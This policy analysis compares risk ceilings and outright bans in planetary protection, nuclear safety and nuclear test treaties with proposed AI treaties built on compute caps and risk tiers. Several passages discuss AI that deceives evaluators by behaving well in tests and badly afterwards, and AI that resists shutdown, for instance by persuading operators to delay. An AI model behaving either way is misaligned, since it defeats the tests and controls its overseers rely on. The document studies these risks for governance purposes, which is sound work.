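The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes the standard that space agencies use to avoid carrying life from one world to another. Its strictest rules cover spacecraft that return to Earth from places that might have life. For these missions, COSPAR (2021) requires planners to contain any unsterilised material from the other world, along with any returning equipment that touched it. It also requires the "absolute prohibition of destructive impact upon return", since a crash could break the container and release an organism that nobody knows how to control.

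This prohibition is unusual because it forbids an accident. A food company can obey a ban on a dye by leaving it out, but a space agency returning a capsule to Earth can't guarantee that it won't crash. The agency can only make a crash extremely unlikely or make the container strong enough to survive one. Someone must still decide what probability of an accident is low enough, even though the ban is worded as absolute.

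To reduce the risk that outbound spacecraft would contaminate other planets with microbes from Earth, COSPAR accepted two limits in a 1964 resolution as "tentatively recommended interim objectives". A spacecraft meant to land on a planet or enter its atmosphere had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one living organism. An unsterilised craft meant only to fly past or orbit could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident. At that limit, 100 such missions would have about a 0.3% chance of at least one accidental impact.

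Engineers can calculate how much sterilisation would meet the limit, although they cannot confirm the result by inspecting the lander. Suppose a lander starts with a million bacterial spores, and each hour of heating kills 90% of the survivors. After ten hours, the expected number of survivors is 0.0001. This is almost the same as a 1-in-10,000 chance that any survive, because the number is so small. Laboratory tests can measure how fast heating kills spores, but the calculation also assumes that the last few die as readily as the rest, which may be false if some belong to an unusually hardy strain.

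The same method can't show that a returned sample is safe, because no one has an alien organism to test it on. COSPAR (2025) has since introduced probability-based assessments for contamination of icy worlds in the outer Solar System. It also added guidance on bringing samples back from these worlds, which had been missing even for Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus, where scientists think life is possible.

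One of the new thresholds is the lowest temperature at which life from Earth can function. COSPAR had good reason not to rely on liquid water alone, since some brines on Earth stay liquid below −40°C but are uninhabitable because so little of their water is available to living things. Temperature is therefore a proxy for whether microbes could grow, and the scientific case for using it is fairly direct.

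COSPAR's policy is not legally binding, but it supports duties that are. Its preamble cites Articles VI and IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Article VI makes states responsible for what their agencies and companies do in space, and Article IX obliges states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds and adverse changes to Earth's environment (COSPAR, 2024). The treaty does not contain the numerical limits, so scientists can update them without asking every government to ratify an amendment. A COSPAR panel recommends changes, and the organisation's Bureau and Council vote on them.

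Enforcement is weak because the team planning a mission estimates the probabilities, the team's own government decides whether to approve the flight, and COSPAR has no inspectors. The ban on destructive impact is also untested, since no spacecraft has yet brought back a sample from Mars, Europa or Enceladus.

### "Practical elimination" at nuclear plants

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety standards require designers of nuclear power plants to "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that could lead to an early or a large radioactive release. An early release is one that happens before measures such as evacuation could fully protect the people nearby. A large release is one too extensive for protective measures to suffice if they are limited to a certain area and time.

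The designer lists the sequences that could end in such a release, identifies the features that would prevent each one, and assesses how well those features work. The designer then shows that each sequence is either physically impossible or, "with a high level of confidence", extremely unlikely.

Showing that an accident is physically impossible is stronger than showing that it is unlikely. For example, hydrogen can't burn without oxygen, so filling the building around a reactor with nitrogen rules out a hydrogen explosion there for as long as the nitrogen remains. This argument doesn't require an estimate of how often sparks occur.

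Other accidents remain possible in principle, such as the sudden rupture of the thick steel vessel that holds the reactor core. The plant's other safety systems might not be able to cope with this, so the designer has to base the safety case on the quality of the steel, generous safety margins and repeated inspections for cracks.

To claim with high confidence that an accident is extremely unlikely, a designer must calculate a low probability and also justify confidence in it. Suppose the designer's best estimate is 1 in 10 million a year, but they can't rule out 1 in 10,000. They then can't make the claim, even though the best estimate is low. A ceiling on AI risk could include the same safeguard by applying to the top of the plausible range instead of the middle.

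The IAEA's definition of practical elimination contains no number. The plant's operator argues that the definition has been met and the national regulator judges the argument, so two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same reactor. IAEA standards also generally don't bind a government unless it adopts them in its own law. Practical elimination is a good model for proving that a near-absolute rule has been met, but these weaknesses make it a poor model for an agreement between governments that distrust each other.

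### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts this at about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The largest earlier American test, in 1954, had a yield of 15,000 kilotons, and the largest earlier Soviet test, in 1961, had a yield of about 50,000 kilotons.

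The limit also affected current practice, since both countries had carried out many tests above 150 kilotons in the previous decade, according to a 1976 American government text in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. A companion treaty applied the same maximum to individual explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Without it, either country could have tested a weapon above the limit by describing the explosion as peaceful.

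Together, the agreements on nuclear testing come closest of the four cases to the structure of a hybrid limit. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests of any size in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal under conditions listed in *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. Weapon tests had to take place at specified sites and stay within 150 kilotons, and no radioactive debris could be detectable outside the testing country's territory. The rules therefore banned some tests outright and allowed others up to a numerical ceiling, but that ceiling limited the size of the explosion rather than the probability of harm.

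Weapon designers could not predict a yield exactly, so a country that aimed for the 150-kiloton limit would exceed it about half the time. American officials planned for this, and a U.S. State Department record mentions a requirement for measures "to reduce the probability of yields in excess" of the threshold. That requirement amounts to a small risk ceiling inside the testing programme.

How often a country breaches the 150-kiloton limit depends heavily on how far below it the country plans its tests. Suppose actual yields vary around the planned yield with a standard deviation of 10% of that yield. A test planned at 125 kilotons would have about a 2% chance of exceeding the limit, so a country that conducted 20 such tests a year would expect a breach roughly every two years. If it planned them all at 140 kilotons, it would expect almost five breaches a year.

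The two governments discussed the problem in 1974 and 1976. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces their understanding, in which both promised to make every effort to comply and acknowledged that "slight, unintended breaches" might happen. One or two a year would not count as a violation, although either side could ask for consultations about them. This tolerance would comfortably cover the country that planned its tests at 125 kilotons, but not the one that planned them at 140. The tolerance seems a sensible way to handle honest error, since a state that exploited it would gain only one or two slightly larger tests a year.

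The other government faced a separate uncertainty when it tried to measure the explosion from abroad. The strength of the seismic waves from an underground test depends on the size of the explosion, but also on the density of the rock, how much water it contains and how deep the water table is. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a legal test of 140 kilotons might look like 210, while an illegal one of 200 might look like 133.

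*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a report by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. A strong seismic signal could support that charge, but it could not prove that the bomb had been too large without good knowledge of the rock at the Soviet site.

The dispute took place before the treaty was in force. Neither country had ratified it, though in 1976 each had separately announced that it would observe the limit. According to FAS, the two countries agreed on new verification protocols in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after they signed it. The Arms Control Association lists seismic monitoring, on-site inspection and hydrodynamic measurement as the verification methods. Hydrodynamic measurement uses instruments near the explosion to track the shock wave through the rock,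 which avoids much of the uncertainty of seismic monitoring from another continent.

### Which numbers had data, and which could another state check?

| Case | What is banned | What is counted | Who estimates | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Nothing directly, as the bands only guide rule-makers | Deaths and frequency of accidents | Governments and industry groups | A group of experts at IMO |
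| Planetary protection | Destructive impact of a returning craft that may carry life | Chance of contaminating another world | Mission planners | Their own government |
| Nuclear plants | Accident sequences that lead to an early or large release | No fixed number | Designers and operators | The national regulator |
| Nuclear tests | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Explosive yield | The testing state in advance, the other state afterwards | The other state |

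Shipping has the best data on actual harm. Thousands of similar vessels have sailed for decades, and there are records of their accidents, though some go unreported. Nuclear engineers have good data on pumps and valves but few severe accidents to study, so they have to estimate the risk for a whole plant from the failure rates of its parts. COSPAR's limits for outgoing spacecraft can draw on laboratory measurements of sterilisation, but there are no comparable data on the danger from an organism brought back to Earth.

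Both parties to the test ban had set off many bombs and could compare the yields with the signals they produced. Those data helped them measure explosions, but not the danger the treaty was meant to reduce. Nobody had to show that a 150-kiloton limit made nuclear war less likely by a certain amount, and agreeing on such a figure would have been very hard.

The test-ban limit is also the only number in these cases that a rival state could check for itself. A state can measure the seismic waves from another state's test without its permission, and when those measurements proved too imprecise, the two governments could agree to put better instruments near the explosion. A foreign port inspector can confirm that a ship carries the required equipment, but not that its risk of a disaster is below 1 in 1,000 a year. To check a claim about a spacecraft or a reactor, another government would need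 the design documents and would have to accept the assumptions behind the calculation.

None of the four cases is a precedent for rival states enforcing a ceiling on each other's estimated probability of catastrophe. The two that come closest to working internationally rely instead on checking a ship's equipment or a bomb's yield. A treaty on AI would need a similar quantity to inspect. It would also need evidence connecting that quantity to harm, which the test ban did not need.

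## AI treaty proposals with a prohibited top tier

No treaty yet puts a hybrid limit on AI, but researchers and campaigners have been designing them since 2023. Most designs rely on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). As with the yield of a bomb, a rival state has some chance of checking this amount, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make. Nearly all the designs have a top tier in which nobody may build a model, or only a joint international laboratory may. They differ over what a developer must show below that tier, and none gives a figure for the maximum acceptable risk.

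### Three properties and a compute cap

The tiers in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) come close to a full hybrid limit. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, ranks systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight. It is strong in generality if it can do many kinds of task, including ones its developers did not train it for, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. The institute calls a system that is strong in all three "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

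| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One strong property | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two strong properties | Registration with the developer's national authority | An approved assessment that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certified mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications |
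| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition in Tier 4 lasts until states agree to lift the cap.

The institute puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, in Tier 1 because it beats any human at that task but is neither general nor autonomous. OpenAI's o3, a general model that could answer science questions at PhD level, is in Tier 2.

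Counting properties is simple but ignores what a system could be used for. The institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board and video games, as an example of a system strong in both generality and intelligence. MuZero would be in Tier 2, so its developer would need a numerical bound on the risk of major harm. GPT-4 is strong only in generality by the institute's definitions, so it would need no more than an audit, although far more people could misuse it.

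A company also has to register a Tier 2 model, or get a plan approved for a Tier 3 model, before training, when it doesn't yet know what the model can do. Tier 4 avoids this problem because a company can calculate the computation for a training run in advance.

The design bans the top tier internationally but has only national risk ceilings below it. For Tiers 2 and 3, the developer needs approval from the national authorities "wherever the system can be used". A company with customers in 100 countries might face 100 authorities, each with its own authorised level of risk. In practice, the strictest country that the company could not afford to leave would probably set the limit. A model that anyone can download could be used anywhere, so it would presumably need approval everywhere.

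### Why the demands for proof rise

The Future of Life Institute explains that systems in higher tiers are harder to control and could do more harm. That would justify a lower risk limit in each higher tier, but it doesn't fully explain why Tier 3 calls for a different kind of evidence. A better reason is that risk estimates become less trustworthy as systems become more capable.

Auditors can learn a lot by attacking a system that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The institute expects an AGI to be able to deceive people and make long-term plans. Such a system might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, so even a very large number of successful tests would not support a low estimate of risk. A mathematical proof avoids this weakness because it covers every case its assumptions allow, not just a sample of behaviour. Britain's safety regulator similarly adopts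 stricter measures as uncertainty grows.

The institute cites nuclear power as a precedent for the numerical bound in Tier 2, stating that US plants are allowed only if experts approve a study putting the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission document that sets a goal 100 times less strict, with the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. A fleet of 100 reactors would average one damaged core a century at the regulator's rate and one every 10,000 years at the institute's.

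The mistake doesn't affect the institute's main point, which is that regulators can require a dangerous industry to meet a numerical risk limit. But a negotiator who applied the figure to AI would be setting a much stricter standard than the nuclear industry has to meet.

### Whether anyone could meet Tier 3

Tier 3 requires formal verification, in which engineers write down exactly what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it always does so. A developer's proof would have to cover cybersecurity, controllability, resistance to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove. The institute also wants proof that the system will never resist being turned off.

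Writing the specification may be harder than proving that a system meets it. Engineers can prove that a program never reads the wrong part of a computer's memory because "memory" and "reads" have exact definitions in computing, but "resists being turned off" has no such definition. A system might resist by persuading an operator to wait until tomorrow, and ruling that out would require a mathematical description of persuasion and of the operator. Malicious use is similarly hard to specify, because whether an answer about chemistry helps a poisoner depends partly on what the poisoner already knows.

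It is also unclear what to verify, because a modern AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The institute suggests that, instead of releasing such "black-box" networks, developers have AI write ordinary code, with proofs, that does the same job. AI has become much better at writing both code and proofs since early 2025, so this idea is more plausible than it may have seemed then. But better proofs don't supply the missing specification, and reproducing everything a general model can do in verifiable code would take far more work than verifying a program with one purpose.

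Tier 3 is therefore a second ban in practice. The institute nearly admits this in the same document when it says of AGI that "we have no idea how to control it".

In February 2025 the institute kept o3 out of Tier 3 because the model was not strongly autonomous. Companies have since turned their general models into agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. The leading models of 2026 appear to meet all three definitions, so the ban would prevent their release even if the developers had used much less than 10^27 FLOP.

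### Counting the computation

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the institute, proposes the same two hard caps on training and running AI, together with strict legal liability and tiered regulation. The tiers, set out in the *Appendixes*, differ from the institute's mainly in what they require of an AGI below the caps. Its developer needs a safety case instead of formal verification. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Under Aguirre's proposal, the case must guarantee that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level and that the system meets requirements such as controllability and "alignment with human values".

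Aguirre's version is closer to a true hybrid limit, since a risk ceiling applies right up to the ban. It is also easier to meet, because a safety case can combine tests, proofs and expert judgement. However, regulators would again have to trust an estimate of what a deceptive system might do.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre pays more attention than most to how computation should be counted. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model, then uses that model's answers to train a smaller one with another 3 × 10^26. The second run alone would be well within the cap, but the proposal counts both toward the smaller model's total, which at 1.2 × 10^27 exceeds it. Fine-tuning and preparing training data also count. Discarded failed attempts do not, and the counting stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input.

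The other cap, 10^20 FLOP per second, limits how fast a system may run after training. That is roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed, and a system running at that rate would use 10^27 FLOP in just under four months. Aguirre's definition covers only the computation that could have influenced a given series of outputs. A company with millions of unrelated customer conversations could count each one separately, while a huge team of AI agents that shared its results would count as a single system. The distinction is sensible, because the team could do things that no single conversation could. It would be hard to enforce from outside, though, because both uses would appear as heavy activity in a data centre.

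In Aguirre's example, the US government would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the training cap. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and large chip clusters would need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries able to make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency, which could lower the caps as algorithms improved or raise them if safety guarantees became strong enough.

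### A ceiling on extinction risk

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), written for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, proposed an earlier design that combined a ban with an explicit ceiling on the probability of human extinction. Only a proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a secure laboratory under international control, could train models with more than 10^24 FLOP. For models between a lower "danger threshold" and that level, developers would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was under a limit set by MAGIC. Models below the danger threshold would be free of MAGIC's rules.

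The proposal differs from the safety policies that AI companies were adopting at the time mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Miotti objected that those policies let a company continue until auditors found a dangerous capability, whereas a nuclear operator has to show in advance that a plant is safe. Miotti's examples of suitable evidence include proof that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But Miotti conceded that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If so, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application, and the middle tier would become another ban, like the institute's Tier 3.

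Miotti's nuclear example also shows how easily a risk limit can become ambiguous. In one sentence, the US regulator's 0.1% limit refers both to an increase in cancer rates and to the chance that a reactor will increase cancer risks at all. A reactor certain to raise local cancer rates by 0.05% would meet the limit in the first sense but far exceed it in the second.

The accompanying legal text almost entirely omits the risk ceiling. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the danger threshold at 10^21 FLOP, a millionth of the Future of Life Institute's cap. Developers between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP must show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards". The draft lists probabilistic risk assessment only as an example of these and requires no particular result from it, so two governments could comply while accepting very different risks.

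The ban, by contrast, became broader, covering military as well as civilian systems, and possession and use as well as development. Miotti estimated that 10^24 FLOP was around the size of ChatGPT, so states would have had to withdraw products that people were already using. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains) however little computation they need. This would cover a dangerous model that a better algorithm had made possible to train with less computation, but inspectors would have to agree on what counts as human-level.

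The draft also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now mostly train with 16-bit or smaller numbers because it is faster, so a government that read the definition literally could leave most of a training run uncounted.

### Joint laboratories between the ceiling and the ban

A joint laboratory lets states study powerful models without competing to build them, but proposals differ on whether to limit the laboratory itself. Miotti's proposal sets no fixed upper limit for MAGIC, which could develop powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), proposed by Tolga Bilge in 2023, would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and prohibit models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP altogether, according to Scholefield and colleagues.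 The laboratory could therefore train models with up to 250 times as much compute as anyone else.

Computation doesn't determine the tiers in the Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) paper *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. States would first sign a convention on broad aims and then negotiate separate protocols. The protocol on safety would divide AI systems into four tiers according to their assessed risk to the world:

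- Negligible risk needs no international rules.
- Manageable risk needs a licence, under common standards that might include outside testing and protection of the model's weights.
- Tolerable risk is allowed only in an international joint laboratory.
- Unacceptable risk is forbidden everywhere until better safeguards can reduce it to a tolerable level.

"Tolerable" has a narrower meaning in the CIGI protocol than in British safety regulation. A British chemical company may run a tolerable risk itself, but the protocol would require an AI developer to hand tolerable-risk work to an international body. The protocol's licensed tier, for "manageable" risk, is the closer match to Britain's tolerable region.

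Cass-Beggs and colleagues separate the political question of how much risk to accept from the scientific question of how much risk a system poses. A council of governments would answer the political question, and a scientific commission would advise on the scientific one. The paper suggests looking at limits in other industries and mentions the 1-in-10,000 figure for severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core, but leaves the AI figures to the negotiators.

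Where scientists disagree, regulators would use the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range. This addresses well the worry that companies will choose assumptions that produce low risk estimates, and it gives them a reason to pay for better research. But much would depend on how "reasonable" is defined, because one pessimistic but respectable estimate could stop a whole line of development.

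The CIGI ban on the top tier is in effect a second, higher risk ceiling rather than a prohibition that holds whatever the benefits. Like the upper threshold of Koessler and colleagues, it fails if the risk estimate is too low. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would also let governments consider benefits, such as faster medical advances, when they decide what to tolerate, and would let the international community authorise an otherwise unacceptable system.

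The protocol would need to specify whether the tiers refer to risk before or after safeguards. Suppose a model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if a company ran it, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance if it ran inside an isolated laboratory. The higher figure might put the model in the forbidden tier and the lower one in the tolerable tier.

### Pausing one model at a time

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed these and other proposals before recommending a "conditional" treaty. Their treaty uses a compute threshold to determine which models need scrutiny, but has no level of computation above which all development stops. The AI safety institutes that several governments have set up would choose the threshold. Earlier proposals would begin regulation anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range.

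Above the threshold, institutes or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during its development, with some access to its internal workings. Auditors would also examine the developer's security and management. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk, and if they found that it did, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. A joint laboratory would not be exempt. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

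A treaty like this would be easier to sign than one with a fixed cap, because governments would not have to give up any type of model in advance. But it would rely more on evaluations, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a warning from Britain's institute that these cannot currently certify a system as safe. They suggest that institutes could also ask for safety cases showing that risks stay below "quantified levels". This would add a risk ceiling, but it is optional and they give no figures. An institute under pressure from its own government could say it was convinced by weak evidence, and the treaty would give other states little basis for objecting.

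### A halt with no risk number

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, propose relying almost entirely on prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

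The agreement has no risk ceiling because Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could apply one. They think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human values, including the regulators who would have to judge a developer's safety case. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists. Once someone has trained one, governments have to control everyone who might run it, which is more intrusive than controlling a few large training runs.

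Their case for a ban nonetheless rests partly on a numerical estimate of risk. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry would be allowed to take such a risk. Spread evenly over 50 years, a 10% chance is about 1 in 500 a year. This is 20 times the US goal for reactor core damage, and extinction would be far worse. On that estimate, any plausible ceiling would rule out superintelligence, so it would have the same effect as a ban. Someone who put the risk at one in a million could accept the same ceiling but reject the ban.

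A compute cap alone would soon become ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take only 10^24 in a little over six years. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", and this is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. Interviews and whistleblower programmes would be useful, since they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

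The agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At half their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 16 of these chips would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Breaking the ban with a single hidden cluster of the permitted size would therefore be slow.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, which stops developers from using those models to get around the main cap. A related draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IV*, would allow exceptions for particular activities if two-thirds of an executive council agreed.

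Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last decades. They accept that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger for the strictest rule | What it stops | Can the ban end? | Risk number below it |
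|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 per second in use | Training and release | Yes, if states agree | An "authorised level" in Tier 2, with no figure; proof in Tier 3 |
| Aguirre | The same | Training and release | Yes, if states agree | An "authorised level" in Tiers 2 and 3, with no figure |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | Development outside MAGIC; the draft treaty adds possession and use | Yes, with compelling evidence of safety | A limit on extinction risk, with no figure; absent from the draft treaty |
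| TAISC | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Development, even in the joint laboratory | No, according to Scholefield and colleagues | None that they report |
| CIGI | "Unacceptable" assessed risk | Development anywhere | Yes, once safeguards make the risk tolerable | Thresholds for a council to set |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A finding of unacceptable risk | Further development of that model | Yes, as it is only a pause | Optional "quantified levels", with no figure |
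| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | New training, and some research at any scale | Yes, after strong evidence that alignment works | None |

TAISC is the only proposal whose ban may have no condition for ending it. Even that is doubtful, because Scholefield and colleagues use "unconditionally" both for this ban and for the CIGI ban, which is plainly conditional. In the other proposals, the prohibition is a moratorium that lasts until states are satisfied about safety. A moratorium like this is still stricter than a tripwire, because a single company cannot end it by adding its own safeguards.

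### Today's training runs against the caps

The largest training run with a well-known public estimate is xAI's run for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is half the Future of Life Institute's cap, 20 times the TAISC limit and 500 times the cap in Miotti's and MIRI's proposals. The CIGI protocol and the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues set no specific level of computation.

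A company may have crossed the 10^27 FLOP cap during 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest training run has kept growing at that rate since Grok 4, it would have passed the cap around the end of 2025 and would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026. This is only an extrapolation from one unusually large run, and developers often keep the figures for their newest models secret. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 and finds that growth is still exponential, but warns that recent estimates are uncertain. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

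The lower caps are far below the amount of compute the industry uses or is expected to use to train its models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, all of which would break the TAISC limit. States that adopted a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be asking companies to stop training much more modest models, of a kind that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

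The 10^27 FLOP cap has the opposite problem, because data centers can exceed it increasingly quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could reach the cap in a little over two months. Lee expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to be able to do more than 225 runs a month by the end of 2027. That site could reach the cap in about a week, so monthly inspections could miss an entire illegal training run.

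## Writing and testing the numerical ceiling below the ban

The AI treaty proposals do not give a figure for the maximum risk allowed below their bans. Setting one requires more than choosing a probability, because the same number can be strict or lax depending on which harms count, over what period, and how cautiously assessors estimate the risk.

### What the drafters must specify

A basic ceiling has a severity *S*, a period *T* and a limit *p*, but an inspector would need more detail. For instance, a treaty might let the release of any one model add at most 1 in 100,000 to the chance that an event kills at least 1,000 people worldwide within 12 months. It might also require the developer to show this with 95% confidence. Changing almost any of these terms would make the rule stricter or looser.

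The range of harms matters because a limit that covers fewer kinds of accident should be lower. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to the old total. A treaty that applied a limit meant for biological attacks to every AI harm would be much stricter than its drafters intended.

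Severity can also refer to an event, such as a terrorist group obtaining a biological weapon. The probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate than a number of deaths, but an acceptable probability is harder to choose, since some groups that obtain a weapon will never manage to use it.

Aviation counts risk per flight-hour and the nuclear industry counts it per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies' planning. But a group might take several years to build a biological weapon with a model's help, and the resulting deaths would then fall outside that period. The US nuclear regulator also limits the area it considers, counting people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk. An AI ceiling would probably have to cover the whole world.

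The drafters also need a rule for deciding when a model has caused a harm. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's action. Koessler and colleagues would start with that test and perhaps count only direct effects, which would include attacks by a model's users but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs. But if an attacker consults three models from three countries and any one of them would have been enough, removing a single model would not have prevented the attack, so none of the three counts as a cause under this test.

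Finally, a limit on each model's risk does not limit the total risk. If 200 models are in service and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 2%. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, objects that most discussion concerns individual companies, although society bears the risk from all of them together. A worldwide ceiling would address this, but governments would have to divide the permitted risk among themselves, and earlier developers might use it all before newcomers arrive.

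### Added risk or total risk

When AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. Otherwise a developer would be held responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues would express the increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The argument for marginal risk is weaker for dangers that AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control.

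A marginal ceiling limits how much risk a new AI model may add to a baseline, so its effect depends on whether the baseline includes models already in use. Suppose the chance of a major attack is 1% a year and each new model adds 0.1 percentage points. If the baseline rises with every release, a ceiling of 0.2 points allows all of them, and after ten releases the chance of an attack has doubled to 2% a year. Fixing the baseline at its level in a particular year would prevent this.

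A fixed baseline becomes harder to measure over time. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without AI to become harder to observe, because attackers will use AI in ways that nobody notices. Public records of software vulnerabilities typically don't mention AI even where other sources confirm its role. Researchers may eventually have to compare how well volunteers do with and without a model, which measures skill at a task but not how often people attack.

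Total risk seems the better quantity to limit for irreversible harms, because a civilisation that accepts many small increases in the chance of extinction faces their combined risk, regardless of which developers caused them.

### Extending the British figure

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. To extend this to larger disasters, someone has to decide how quickly the allowed frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. HSE's withdrawn circular for inspectors assumed that it falls in proportion, which gives:

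F(*N*) = 0.01 / *N* a year

Dutch authorities divide by the square of the number of deaths instead. Starting both formulas from the same British limit shows how much the choice matters:

| Deaths, at least | Limit if it falls in proportion | Limit if it falls with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
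| 8.2 billion (everyone alive) | About 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 130 billion billion |

Under the proportional formula, the frequency multiplied by the deaths is always 0.01 a year, so a death counts equally whether it happens in a small accident or a huge one. The squared formula gives large accidents extra weight. In its circular, HSE leaned towards the proportional approach. It reported that researchers had questioned the extra weight, and it told inspectors to use expected deaths to guide their judgements.

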